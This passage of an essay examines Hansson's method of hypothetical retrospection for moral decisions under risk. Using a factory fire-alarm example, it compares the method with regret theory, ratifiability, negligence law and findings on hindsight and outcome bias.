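Regret theory's answer also depends on Q. If Q raises differences to some other power, again keeping the sign, the owner chooses the alarm for any power between about 1.13 and 4.33. Below that range the owner installs nothing, and above it the owner buys sprinklers. The right power depends on how strongly the owner reacts to large regrets. That reaction may help to predict what the owner will do, but workers could fairly ask why their safety should depend on it.

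Regret theory does not reliably favour caution either. For the investor, the same squaring gives 0.02 × 810,000 − 0.98 × 10,000 = 6,400 in favour of buying the share. Squaring gives extra weight to the large difference, which comes from the fire in the owner's case and the boom in the investor's. Hypothetical retrospection can treat the two cases differently. An investor who stayed out can defend that choice after a boom by pointing to the odds, but one who lost the family's savings on a 1 in 50 chance of a boom would find it much harder to explain why they took the risk.

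### Sugden's self-recrimination

Sugden later saw that the theory left out blame. In *Regret, recrimination and rationality* (1985), he distinguished the unpleasantness of having missed a better result from that of finding that one chose badly, which he called *self-recrimination*. He wrote that the strength of regret may depend on how far the person "blames himself for his original decision". He accepted that leaving blame out was a useful simplification for many problems, but thought it a serious obstacle to developing the theory further. Vravosinos's *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games* opens with this passage.

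Sugden's approach is the closest of the formal ones to Hansson's, because his idea of self-recrimination is close to Weber's decision-making regret. After a fire, the owner with no protection has plenty of reason for self-recrimination, while the owner with the alarm has little, even if they wish they had installed sprinklers.

Sugden's view still differs greatly from Hansson's because Sugden treats self-recrimination as something unpleasant that a person may want to avoid. Its importance therefore depends on how unpleasant that person finds it. A callous owner would feel very little after a fatal fire, and so would have little reason to buy an alarm. A very anxious owner might feel terrible about a death that nobody could have prevented. Hansson asks whether the blame would be justified, and the answer is the same for both owners if they had the same options and information. Someone can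 also accept a bad feeling in return for enough money, but endangering workers does not become permissible because the owner earns more from it.

### Circular preferences and unchosen options

Preferences can be circular under regret theory, which is a well-known formal problem. Suppose a farmer can plant one of three crops, and dry, normal and wet years are equally likely. The table gives the utility of each crop.

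| Crop | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each crop has an expected utility of 2. A does worse than B by 1 in two kinds of year and better by 2 in the third. Squaring the differences while keeping their signs gives −1, −1 and 4, which add up to a positive number, so the farmer prefers A. By the same arithmetic, the farmer prefers B to C, and C to A.

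The standard objection is that such a person is a "money pump". A trader could keep charging the farmer a small fee to swap one kind of seed for a preferred kind until the farmer had no money left. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, accept that the theory permits circular preferences between pairs. They extend it to choices among more than two options and show that someone with such preferences would not keep swapping forever or go bankrupt under the extended theory.

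Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that adding an option that the chooser rejects can change which of the other options they choose. Suppose the factory owner could also rent the building to a fireworks dealer, for a gain of 20 units without a fire and a loss of 200 with one. The best result without a fire is now a gain of 20, so every other option has 20 more units of regret if there is no fire.

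| Option | Regret without a fire | Regret with a fire | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 85 | 85 |
| Alarm | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| Sprinklers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fireworks dealer | 0 | 185 | 185 |

The owner rejects the fireworks dealer's offer, which would bring by far the largest regret, but now buys the alarm instead of sprinklers. It is hard to see why a rejected offer should make sprinklers a worse purchase.

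Hansson's method does not completely escape either problem. Its main rule divides the available options into defensible and indefensible ones, and does not rank them in pairs. But the moral judgments people bring to it may still produce a circle. Suppose the three columns of the crop table stand for three people instead of three kinds of year, and the chooser thinks a decision is defensible only if it minimizes the strongest individual complaint. Between A and B, the chooser must take A, because B would leave the third person 2 units worse off, while A would leave each of the others only 1 unit worse off. For the same reason, the chooser must take B over C, and C over A. With all three available, each option leaves one person 2 units short of what they could have had, so the chooser may take any of them. The circle comes from the view about complaints, which the method does not exclude.

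Extra options can also matter, because a retrospection compares the decision with its alternatives. An owner might be able to defend installing nothing if expensive sprinklers were the only protection on the market, but not once a cheap alarm is available. This seems right, because the workers can now complain that the owner didn't install the alarm. The fireworks dealer gives them no new complaint, since no worker hurt in a fire could object that the owner had turned down a more dangerous use of the building.

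When the cheap alarm comes on the market, an owner who would have installed nothing may decide to buy sprinklers, if these are also defensible. This is odd, because the alarm has changed the owner's choice between sprinklers and nothing even though the owner did not buy it. But the owner can explain the change, because the alarm made it indefensible to do nothing, and the main rule left the owner free to choose between the alarm and the sprinklers.

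### Evidence that people anticipate regret

Regret theory has more support as a description of how people choose. Regret is common. In a 1984 study of how people express emotions in words, Shimanoff found that they named only love more often than regret. People also seem to take future regret into account when deciding.

Zeelenberg reports three experiments from 1996 that tested this by varying which results people expected to learn. Participants chose between two equally attractive gambles, one riskier than the other, and always learned the result of the one they chose. In one condition, they would also learn the result of the safer gamble whatever they chose, and most people chose the safer gamble. In another, they would always learn the result of the riskier gamble, and people chose the riskier gamble more often. In both conditions, people could avoid finding out what they had missed by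 choosing the gamble whose result they would learn anyway.

Maximising the expected utility of the money can't explain this pattern, because the extra information did not change anyone's winnings. When participants in one of the experiments explained their choices, those who expected the extra information mentioned regret more often than a control group who did not.

Other researchers have changed behaviour by asking people to think about regret. Simonson found in 1992 that consumers who considered how they would feel after a wrong decision were more likely to choose a well-known, expensive brand over a cheaper, lesser-known one that might have been better. In a 1996 study by Richard and colleagues, people who thought about the regret they might feel after unsafe sex took fewer sexual risks over the next five months. Larrick and Boles found in 1995 that anticipated regret made negotiators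 tougher, which made agreement less likely.

These studies show that thinking about regret can improve decisions but can also distort them. The participants were mostly protecting themselves from a bad feeling, which is a bad incentive for someone who decides on behalf of others. An official who approves a dangerous drug will probably hear about the deaths, but one who rejects a good drug may never learn which patients it would have saved, and so has less regret to fear. Both decisions need a defence, which is owed as much to the patients who died without the good drug as to those the dangerous drug harmed.

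Past regret influences choices too. In another experiment that Zeelenberg describes, from 1997, participants offered someone a share of a sum of money. After the offer was accepted, the researchers told them that the other person would also have accepted either 2 or 10 Dutch guilders less. Those who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret and offered less in a second round, although they believed that round was with a different person. Zeelenberg thinks it is irrational to let regret over past outcomes influence decisions, but notes that such regret may help people learn from their mistakes.

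Zeelenberg views anticipated regret more favourably, holding that it may be rational to take it into account if people can predict accurately how much regret they will feel. This is reasonable for choices that mainly affect oneself, because years of regret are a real harm. In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (2019), the philosopher Mark Schroeder argues that the obvious accounts of why regret matters do not make sense of how people use it in major life decisions. He thinks we can understand its role once we consider how people understand themselves through the story of their lives. The factory owner may also have such concerns, but they do not determine what the owner owes the workers.

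Economists are still developing the theory. Battigalli (2026) extends it to a general class of games, which are situations where each person's result depends on what others do. Battigalli notes that earlier work covered only individual decision-makers and particular games.

### Choices that people know they will regret

Lloyd Humberstone argued in *You'll Regret It* (1980) that people can rationally do something they know they will regret. Zeelenberg cites him for the idea that some decisions always produce regret, and gives the example of a gambler who will regret betting on a horse if it loses and regret not betting more if it wins. Paul Weirich defended the same conclusion with a different argument in *A Bias of Rationality* (1981), and Hansson finds both arguments convincing.

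The factory alarm has the same structure as the horse bet. If there is no fire, the owner would have done better to install nothing, and if there is one, the owner would have done better to install sprinklers. So the alarm is the only one of the three options that is certain not to turn out best, as is often true of compromises. An owner who refused any choice sure to bring outcome regret would rule out the alarm without considering its merits.

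Some philosophers have defended narrower principles against foreseeable regret. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, suggests that a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it makes it rational to regret not having chosen differently. He applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Someone who decides to take only the opaque box will immediately regret leaving the $1,000, since the contents are already fixed. Deciding to take both brings no such regret, so the principle favours that choice.

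Richard Jeffrey proposed a related test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An option is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest expected utility once the person has updated the probabilities to reflect their decision to take it. Hansson describes this as a kind of hypothetical retrospection about probabilities. Jeffrey's chooser asks what they would learn about the world from having made the decision, while Hansson's asks whether the decision was morally permissible. In the factory example, Jeffrey's test doesn't change the calculation, because the owner learns nothing new about the chance of a fire from buying an alarm.

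Frank Arntzenius proposed a more general principle in *No Regrets* (2008). If a person knows that they will rationally value an option at x after learning more, they should value it at x now. Arntzenius used this against evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for. The blog post *Desire Reflection* questions that use, arguing that the principle follows from the corresponding principle about belief, as long as the person only gains information and stays rational. Someone who is sure to learn one of several facts, each of which would make the option worth x, already has enough information to value it at x.

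This does not count against the alarm. The owner expects to value it at −1 if there is no fire and at −41 if there is one, and its present value of −1.4 is the average of these, weighted by their probabilities. The owner can foresee that another option will look better, but not which one. It would be much stranger to buy the alarm while knowing that sprinklers would look better whatever happened.

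Even this narrower kind of regret may be unavoidable. Pruss notes that in some cases with predictors, a person will have regrets whatever they choose. Suppose a reliable predictor has put money in whichever of two closed boxes it expected the person not to take. Deciding to take one box gives the person strong evidence that the money is in the other, so neither choice is ratifiable. Andy Egan has used cases in which no option is ratifiable as counterexamples to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan misapplies the theory by making people commit before they have used all their information about what their acts would cause. He also maintains, against Arntzenius, that a person in such a case can rationally make a choice they know they will regret.

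Hansson's main rule gives a sensible answer here. Whichever box the person takes, they will probably find it empty and wish they had taken the other. But they had no better option, so they can defend either choice.

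## Choosing the futures from which to judge

A factory owner has indefinitely many possible futures to consider, unlike a person choosing between two closed boxes, who has only a few. Hansson therefore offers a rule of thumb, which is to look, for each option, for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. An owner who can defend the option in that future can defend it in all the others, and so doesn't need to examine them.

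### Listing the options

A retrospection compares options, so the search for futures has to start from a good list of them. Hansson's work on nuclear waste shows how easily a list can be too short. Planners who consider only the known methods of permanent burial overlook the options of storing the waste temporarily while they look for a better method, or burying it so that someone can retrieve it later. These options are hardest to defend in different futures. For permanent burial, it is one where engineers find a much safer method the following year, and for temporary storage, one where nobody carries out the promised research.

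A list of options can also leave one out by tying a benefit to a risk. In an example Hansson takes from Judith Thomson, a woman takes a short cut through a dark park, a man assaults her, and his lawyer argues that she had decided to take the risk. Hansson replies that she chose a package of a shorter walk and a risk, because she could not have the short walk without the risk. Her options depended on local officials' decisions about lighting and policing. An official looking back from that evening should therefore compare the dark park with a well-lit one, even though the woman did not have that choice.

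The chooser need not finish listing the options before starting to search for futures from which to judge them. An owner who imagines the burnt-out factory will wonder what they should have done, and the answer may be an unlisted option, such as unlocking a second exit. The owner should then add it to the list and look at all the options again.

### Finding the hardest branch

The branch with the worst outcome is often easier to defend than one with a milder outcome. If an airliner crashed into the factory and killed everyone inside, the owner would have an easy defence, because neither an alarm nor sprinklers would have saved them. A small fire that injures two people is much harder to defend if a cheap alarm would have got them out in time.

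Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn the method into a computer program and describe the search as looking for the most probable developments among those that are hard to defend. In Hansson's 2007 article, probability matters only as part of the defence. This difference matters because if the owner drops improbable branches at the start, they may never consider a fire with a 1 in 100 chance, or ask whether those odds were a good enough reason to go without an alarm.

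### Describing the branches

From each viewpoint, the chooser judges everything that has happened since the decision. Suppose a fire burns a worker, who recovers after two years and receives full compensation. Five years on, there may be no trace of the injury, but the worker still went through it. Hansson thinks it would be absurd to leave forgotten suffering out of a moral evaluation. Kolker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an action makes someone unhappy but the person is compensated before the branch ends, and leave it open for future versions of their program. On Hansson's account, the unhappiness counts. The later *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* acknowledges that the programmed method still judges only from the end of each branch. This matters little if the description of the branch includes what happened on the way.

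The description should also include why people acted. In another version of Hansson's brick example, one bricklayer throws a brick off a roof without looking, and a second aims at a demonstrator but is such a bad shot that the risk of hitting someone is the same. A description of the risk alone would leave out the second bricklayer's intent to hit someone, which is the worst part of what he did.

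Hansson adds that the chooser should, if possible, describe the same aspects of every branch. It would be hard to compare two opera performances after hearing a sound recording of one and watching a silent film of the other. His main example is a choice between 10,000 euros in a month and a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 30,000 euros in a year and otherwise pays nothing.

| Viewpoint | After choosing the money | After choosing the ticket |
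|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | 10,000 euros | An undrawn ticket |
| One year ahead | 10,000 euros, received eleven months ago | 30,000 euros or nothing |

A chooser who looks only one month ahead compares a known sum with a ticket whose result is still unknown. Choosing the ticket is hardest to defend if it loses, and taking the money may be hardest to defend if the ticket wins. Hansson therefore moves the viewpoint to a year ahead, when the result is known in every branch.

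The later viewpoint works only if the chooser also considers the whole year. Suppose the chooser has children and will lose the family's home in two months without the 10,000 euros. Even if the ticket wins, the family will have spent most of the year homeless, and comparing year-end bank balances would leave this out.

Uneven descriptions can also distort the factory case. It is natural to picture a fire as injuries to particular people, but the cost of sprinklers as a line in a budget. A fair comparison would include what else the money could have paid for, such as replacing a machine that injures people.

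### How far ahead to look

Hansson thinks the search will usually stay within a manageable period even without a fixed limit. The further ahead the chooser looks, the less certain the differences between the options' effects become. Distant branches therefore tend to differ less in value, and the chooser has less reason to search them for objections.

For example, suppose an investment makes a firm 50 percentage points more likely to be in profit next year, and chance events then remove a fifth of the remaining difference each year. The difference is about 5 points ten years later, and less than a tenth of a point after thirty years.

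The argument needs a small correction, because only the differences that the chooser can foresee fade with distance. Individual branches can still differ enormously in the far future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the morally significant effects of even ordinary choices are so complex that maximising expected utility may seem infeasible. Buying an alarm might delay a delivery van, which might lead two people to meet, and one of their descendants might start a war. The owner can still easily defend the alarm after that war, because nothing they knew made it more likely with the alarm than without it.

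Irreversible harms are the hard case because the foreseeable difference may hardly fade. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of wiping out a species of fish that already faces a 1% chance of extinction each year from other causes. After a century, the species has about a 37% chance of still existing without the dam and a 33% chance with it. If it faced no other threat, the gap would remain 10 points permanently. The gap shrinks only at the rate the species was likely to die out anyway, and each further year without the species adds to the loss.

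Hansson says only that the search stays out of the distant future in typical cases. He has since written that many environmental effects can be assessed over long periods, because natural phenomena are more predictable than social ones. His rule of thumb therefore still holds, but the search may have to extend far into the future. If planners bury waste in containers that will last 500 years, the branch in which their decision is hardest to defend may well begin after the containers fail, so they have to look that far ahead.

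A workable stopping rule is to keep moving the viewpoint forward in time until the options no longer differ in any way the chooser can foresee. For a permanent loss, one viewpoint soon after the loss is enough, provided the chooser counts its permanence as part of the harm.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* shows the danger of ending the imagined futures too soon. In one example, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. The model covers the two hours until his next delivery and records who survives. But Hal might find the theft hardest to defend a week later, if he still hasn't replaced what he took.

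### When the chooser is gone

Hansson writes in a note that for branches in which the chooser is no longer there or can no longer reason, one may imagine a judge with the same moral standards as the chooser. If the containers are leaking in 500 years, when everyone who chose them is dead, this judge asks whether the planners decided well given what they knew.

Without this device, the method would be far too lenient on some reckless choices. A captain who sails into a storm with passengers on board could ignore every branch in which the ship sinks and everyone dies. Someone making a choice that risked human extinction could likewise ignore every branch in which humanity dies out.

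Hansson wants choosers to imagine only realistic situations, but a judge looking back after human extinction is unrealistic. The captain will never face the drowned passengers' families and knows it, so the exercise may have less force for the captain than for the factory owner. But the reasons against sailing do not depend on anyone surviving to state them.

### The chooser's own later decisions

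Many plans depend on what the chooser will do later. For example, an alarm needs regular testing, and someone who buys one may intend to test it every month. The buyer then has to decide whether to judge the purchase from a future in which the tests stop, or to treat that future only as something to avoid.

Hansson (2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty and Control*. *Epistemic* uncertainty is not knowing something, and *agentive* uncertainty is not having decided it, or not having decided it firmly enough. Before a teacher marks an essay, the student may be uncertain about the grade because they don't know it, and the teacher may be uncertain because they haven't decided it. It is often unclear which kind of uncertainty a person has about their own future conduct.

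One of his examples is a woman who plans to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a twelve-month card. With invented prices of 400 euros for the card and 8 euros for a single visit, the card pays for itself after 50 visits, fewer than half of the 104 she plans. If she is in control of what she will do, she should buy it. But she has read that most beginners give up, and if she regards herself as she would any other beginner, she should pay for each visit. However, buying the card might itself help her to keep going.

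Hansson thinks that people should sometimes treat their own future choices as uncertain and sometimes as under their control. A secret agent resolves never to talk under torture and, relying on this, volunteers for a mission on which the enemy may well capture her, although she knows far more secrets than other agents who could go. She ought to treat her future silence as uncertain. Another woman wants to be faithful to her partner but knows that she is easily seduced when she drinks. Alone in a bar with a man who keeps buying her drinks, she tells herself that it is pointless to try to control herself, and she wakes up full of remorse. She ought to have treated her behaviour that evening as under her control.

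Philosophers have a related dispute about which acts are available to a person. Cohen and Timmerman (2016) observe in *Actualism Has Control Issues* that whether an act is permissible depends on the alternatives, and that it is far from obvious what these are once we consider how the person would freely act. Roughly, *actualists* judge an option by what the person would go on to do, and *possibilists* by the best that the person could go on to do. In the standard example, an expert invited to review a book is the best person to review it but would never finish the review. Possibilists say the expert should accept the invitation, and actualists say the expert should decline.

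A likely later lapse should count as a branch. Kolker and colleagues report that Hansson sees no reason to exclude branches that depend on the chooser's own future choices, since people do not fully control what they will do. Judging from such a branch also explains both of his cases. If the agent gives up her secrets, her earlier resolve not to is a weak defence, because she knew what torture does to people and someone with fewer secrets could have gone. If the woman in the bar claims that she could not help it, her defence is equally weak, because she could have gone home while she was sober. Predicting a lapse is a good reason to avoid plans that would fail if it happened, but it does not excuse the lapse. The expert should decline the review but still deserves criticism for being someone who would not have finished it.

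Treating the lapse as a branch can also help the chooser find better options. An owner who has neglected every other maintenance schedule should imagine a fire in which the untested alarm doesn't go off, and may then decide to pay an outside firm to test the alarm.

Expecting to fail may make failure more likely. Hansson notes that doctors encourage a smoker to quit by saying that success is within the smoker's control, but after a relapse they look for circumstances to change and avoid assigning blame. He thinks people would benefit from treating themselves the same way, but that this is hard because we cannot easily make ourselves believe something just because it would be useful. It may help to consider a possible lapse when choosing a plan, and to stop dwelling on it when carrying the plan out.

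### How the search goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to consider too few branches. One sign of this is that the favoured option's supporters have a ready answer for every future considered. To find missing branches, the chooser can ask someone who dislikes the option when it would look worst, or run a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. If either method produces a new branch that changes the verdict, the list was too short.

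People can also pick branches to favour one option. An owner who does not want sprinklers may imagine them bankrupting the firm, and imagine the alarm only on a night when it works. The remedy is to test every option against the same events, which here means also imagining the alarm in a fire that spreads too fast for a warning to help. Picking branches to suit an option is especially easy when they only have to be possible. That is the only requirement in what *Great Uncertainty* (Hansson, 2004) calls a *mere possibility argument*, which draws its conclusion solely from the fact that an option may lead to some effect.

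The result can also depend on how finely the chooser divides the future. Suppose the owner considers anything with a chance below 1 in 500 too improbable to prepare for. A fire has a chance of 1 in 100, so the owner cannot dismiss it. But the owner could divide it by cause into ten branches, such as faulty wiring, a cigarette or a lightning strike, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. In each branch, the owner could then apparently defend having no alarm by saying that such a fire was too improbable to prepare for.

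Kolker and colleagues prevent this by asking which option has the greater total probability of violating the moral principle in question, whatever branch they are judging from. An owner who follows this rule has to defend the same 1 in 100 chance of a fire whether lightning or something else started it, and gains nothing by dividing the future into more branches.

Branches can sensibly be grouped if the same precaution would have helped in all of them. Suppose a house could catch fire from any of ten causes, one of which is lightning. An alarm gives a warning whatever the cause, so an owner who goes without one has to justify that choice against the combined probability of all ten. A lightning conductor protects against only one cause, so an owner who leaves it out may fairly consider the probability of lightning alone.

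Dividing one option's future more finely than another's causes a different distortion. In the earlier figures, a fire causes a loss of 41 units with the alarm and 15 with sprinklers. Suppose these are averages over day and night fires, which are equally likely. With the alarm, the loss is 70 by day and 12 by night; with sprinklers, it is 25 by day and 5 by night. An owner who divides only the alarm's future will compare its daytime loss of 70 with the sprinklers' average of 15, when the fair comparison is with their daytime loss of 25. The remedy is again to describe all the branches in the same respects.

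## Limiting the judgment to what was known

Even a fair description of a branch includes how events turned out, which nobody knew at the time of the decision. Hansson does not let the imagined judge use that knowledge. An argument from the future must have the form "Given what I then knew, I should then have...", never "Given what I now know". The chooser must decide without knowing which branch will occur, so a verdict that relied on knowing it would not help.

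Hansson states this rule in three ways in the same article, with slightly different meanings. In one version, the judge should rely on the information available at the time; in another, on what the chooser knew then; and in the third, on what the chooser was justified in believing.

### Belief, justified belief and what the chooser could have found out

Suppose two factories have dangerous wiring. An electrician has reported the danger to one owner, but that owner has decided that electricians always exaggerate. The other owner has no report and has seen no sign of trouble, but knows that the building is old and that an inspection would cost very little.

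If the judge goes by what each owner believed, both have a complete defence, since both thought the wiring was safe. This standard would reward wishful thinking and give anyone who feared blame a reason to learn as little as possible. If the judge goes by what each owner was justified in believing, the owner who ignored the report has no defence, but the owner without a report may have one. If the judge goes by what the owners could have found out, neither has a defence.

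Judging people by everything they could have found out is too harsh, because with enough effort they could find out almost anything. It is better to judge them by their justified beliefs, which is also the wording in Hansson's final statement of the principle, and to treat the choice not to investigate as a separate decision. The owner without a report was justified in believing that old wiring is sometimes dangerous and that an inspection was cheap, so skipping the inspection is hard to defend. If an inspection had meant tearing out the walls of a new building, skipping it would have been easy to defend, even if the wiring later caused a fire.

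### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Courts face the same problem whenever someone sues over an accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that a person who sues for negligence in the United States must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The court has to judge the breach by what the defendant should have known before the accident, so an honest belief that nothing could go wrong is not enough if a reasonable person would have known better. Lawyers often phrase this as whether the harm was "foreseeable". Kamin and Rachlinski found that word or a closely related one in 193 Californian statutes.

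Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an injury and L the size of the loss, a defendant who did without the precaution may be liable if

B < P × L.

What the defendant should have known determines P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, loosely based on a real case, shows how much can depend on it. In the experiment's scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge, the river could flood unless an operator was there to raise the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 each winter and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so Hand's formula requires an operator if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. The river has reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years,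 but never the height of the new bridge. The current dock inspector has seen no boat break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector says it happened four or five times in his forty years.

City officials who felt sure that there would be no flood would put P at zero. Officials who had read the records and asked the current inspector would be justified in giving P a low value. If they had also traced the retired inspector, they would have learned that a boat breaks loose in roughly one winter in nine. A loose boat need not cause a flood, but that information would bring P closer to 10%. Whether the city was careless could depend on whether officials should have contacted the retired inspector.

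The law's treatment of knowledge is a good model for Hansson's judge, but Hand's formula is not. In the invented figures for the factory, the alarm costs 1 unit and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing 60 units of harm, so P × L is 0.6, which is less than the alarm's cost. Under the formula, the owner who installed nothing would not be negligent. Expected utility also favors not installing the alarm.

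### Hindsight bias

A judge who is told to ignore the outcome may be unable to. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 article, Fischhoff (2003) describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without learning what had happened. Four other groups each read the same passage with a different outcome added as the true one, so three of these groups believed something false.

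Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome seemed more probable every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who thought the British had won found it much more relevant that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses than did readers who thought the British had lost.

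In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it, which is very close to what Hansson asks of the chooser. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, which is more like an investigator's task. Those who knew an outcome gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

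FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12.

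The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is modest. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations when comparing two equal groups. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. An effect of that size could easily change the verdict in a close case, but it would not make a sensible decision seem outrageous.

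The difference was large in the Duluth case, which was a close one. Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. Some heard a city committee discuss whether to hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told these students to use the probability as it stood when the city decided. Of the students who heard the committee version, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57.7% of those who heard the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

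Each of these groups had only about 25 people, and a trial, unlike a committee hearing, may invite people to look for someone to blame. The students' estimates also clustered around the 10% threshold, so some may have reached a verdict first and chosen a probability to match. Still, most students in the trial group condemned a decision that three quarters of the committee group would have made themselves.

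### Outcome bias

Even a chooser who keeps the probabilities fixed may judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, call this *outcome bias*. To separate it from hindsight bias, they told people all the relevant probabilities. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

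Across all the cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. This probably understates the effect, because each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave each of 692 people one version of the heart case.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after death | Difference in standard deviations |
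|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, but many of the participants seem to reject Hansson's rule, so not all of the effects show people failing to follow it. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some people may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which any good decision has to consider. The 44 people who said that the outcome should not count are a better test of whether someone who accepts the rule can follow it. They too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

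Better records may not solve this problem. An owner can write down "1 in 100", keep to that figure throughout, and still judge the choice more harshly because they have pictured the fire.

### Remedies

Kamin and Rachlinski report that urging people to try harder, making the task more relevant to them and rewarding unbiased answers all failed to reduce hindsight bias. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warnings do not work either, but helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might.

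The most promising remedy is to make people consider how events could have gone differently. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, note that several researchers have neutralised hindsight bias this way. But a general instruction may not be enough. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge told a third group of students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. 56.0% of this group held the city liable, almost the same share as without the instruction. In the studies that succeeded, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported those outcomes. The students were only asked to think about alternatives, and may not have done so.

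Training people to resist biases of many kinds has modest benefits. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations.

Legal scholars have also suggested splitting trials, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the accident. Jurors would presumably still guess that something had gone wrong, because there is a trial. A company that is still deciding does not have this problem, because no accident has happened. It can have one engineer estimate the chance of a fire before another describes what the fire would be like.

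The decision-maker should also write the estimate down. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

### Whether imagining a disaster makes people too cautious

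Hansson recommends his method because the realism of hindsight makes people reflect more seriously, and he describes the method as simulating the effects of afterthought. One of those effects is hindsight bias. An owner who pictures the burnt-out factory may start to feel that a fire was always likely, and then reject any option that would seem inadequate after one. Because hypothetical retrospection takes place before the decision, the bias could distort the decision itself, whereas after a real accident it distorts only how people judge a decision already made.

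In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. If picturing a fire at the factory had the same effect, a 1 in 100 chance would feel like about 1 in 50. That is above the alarm's threshold of 1 in 60, so an owner who minimises expected loss would buy the alarm by mistake. The same owner would still not buy sprinklers, because their threshold is about 1 in 4. A distortion of this size could therefore change a close decision, but it would not make people buy every precaution.

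That calculation is only a guide, because the outcomes in Fischhoff's experiment were all much more probable than the fire, and the students believed that the outcomes had really happened. Experiments in which people imagine a future event as certain are a closer test.

Evidence suggests that outcome bias also affects choices in advance, though not always toward caution. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggest that this is a *prospective outcome bias*. Raising a chance from 10% to 20% helps as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, but with a 20% chance the effort will probably still end in failure, so someone who expects to judge it by its result may think it pointless. A safety officer who expects an accident anyway could therefore neglect a useful precaution.

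The obvious safeguard is to judge from good branches as well as bad ones. In the experiments in *Moral Hindsight*, compared with people who did not know how an action had turned out, those who knew it had caused harm judged it less permissible, and those who knew it had caused no harm judged it more permissible. A chooser who imagines only bad branches is therefore exposed only to the error that makes choices look worse.

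However, the two errors do not automatically cancel out. Under the main rule, one unfair verdict after a fire is enough to exclude an option, however good it looks in the other branches, so the chooser still has to reconsider any verdicts that differ only because of the outcome. Good branches also limit caution more simply, because an expensive precaution such as sprinklers is hardest to defend in them.

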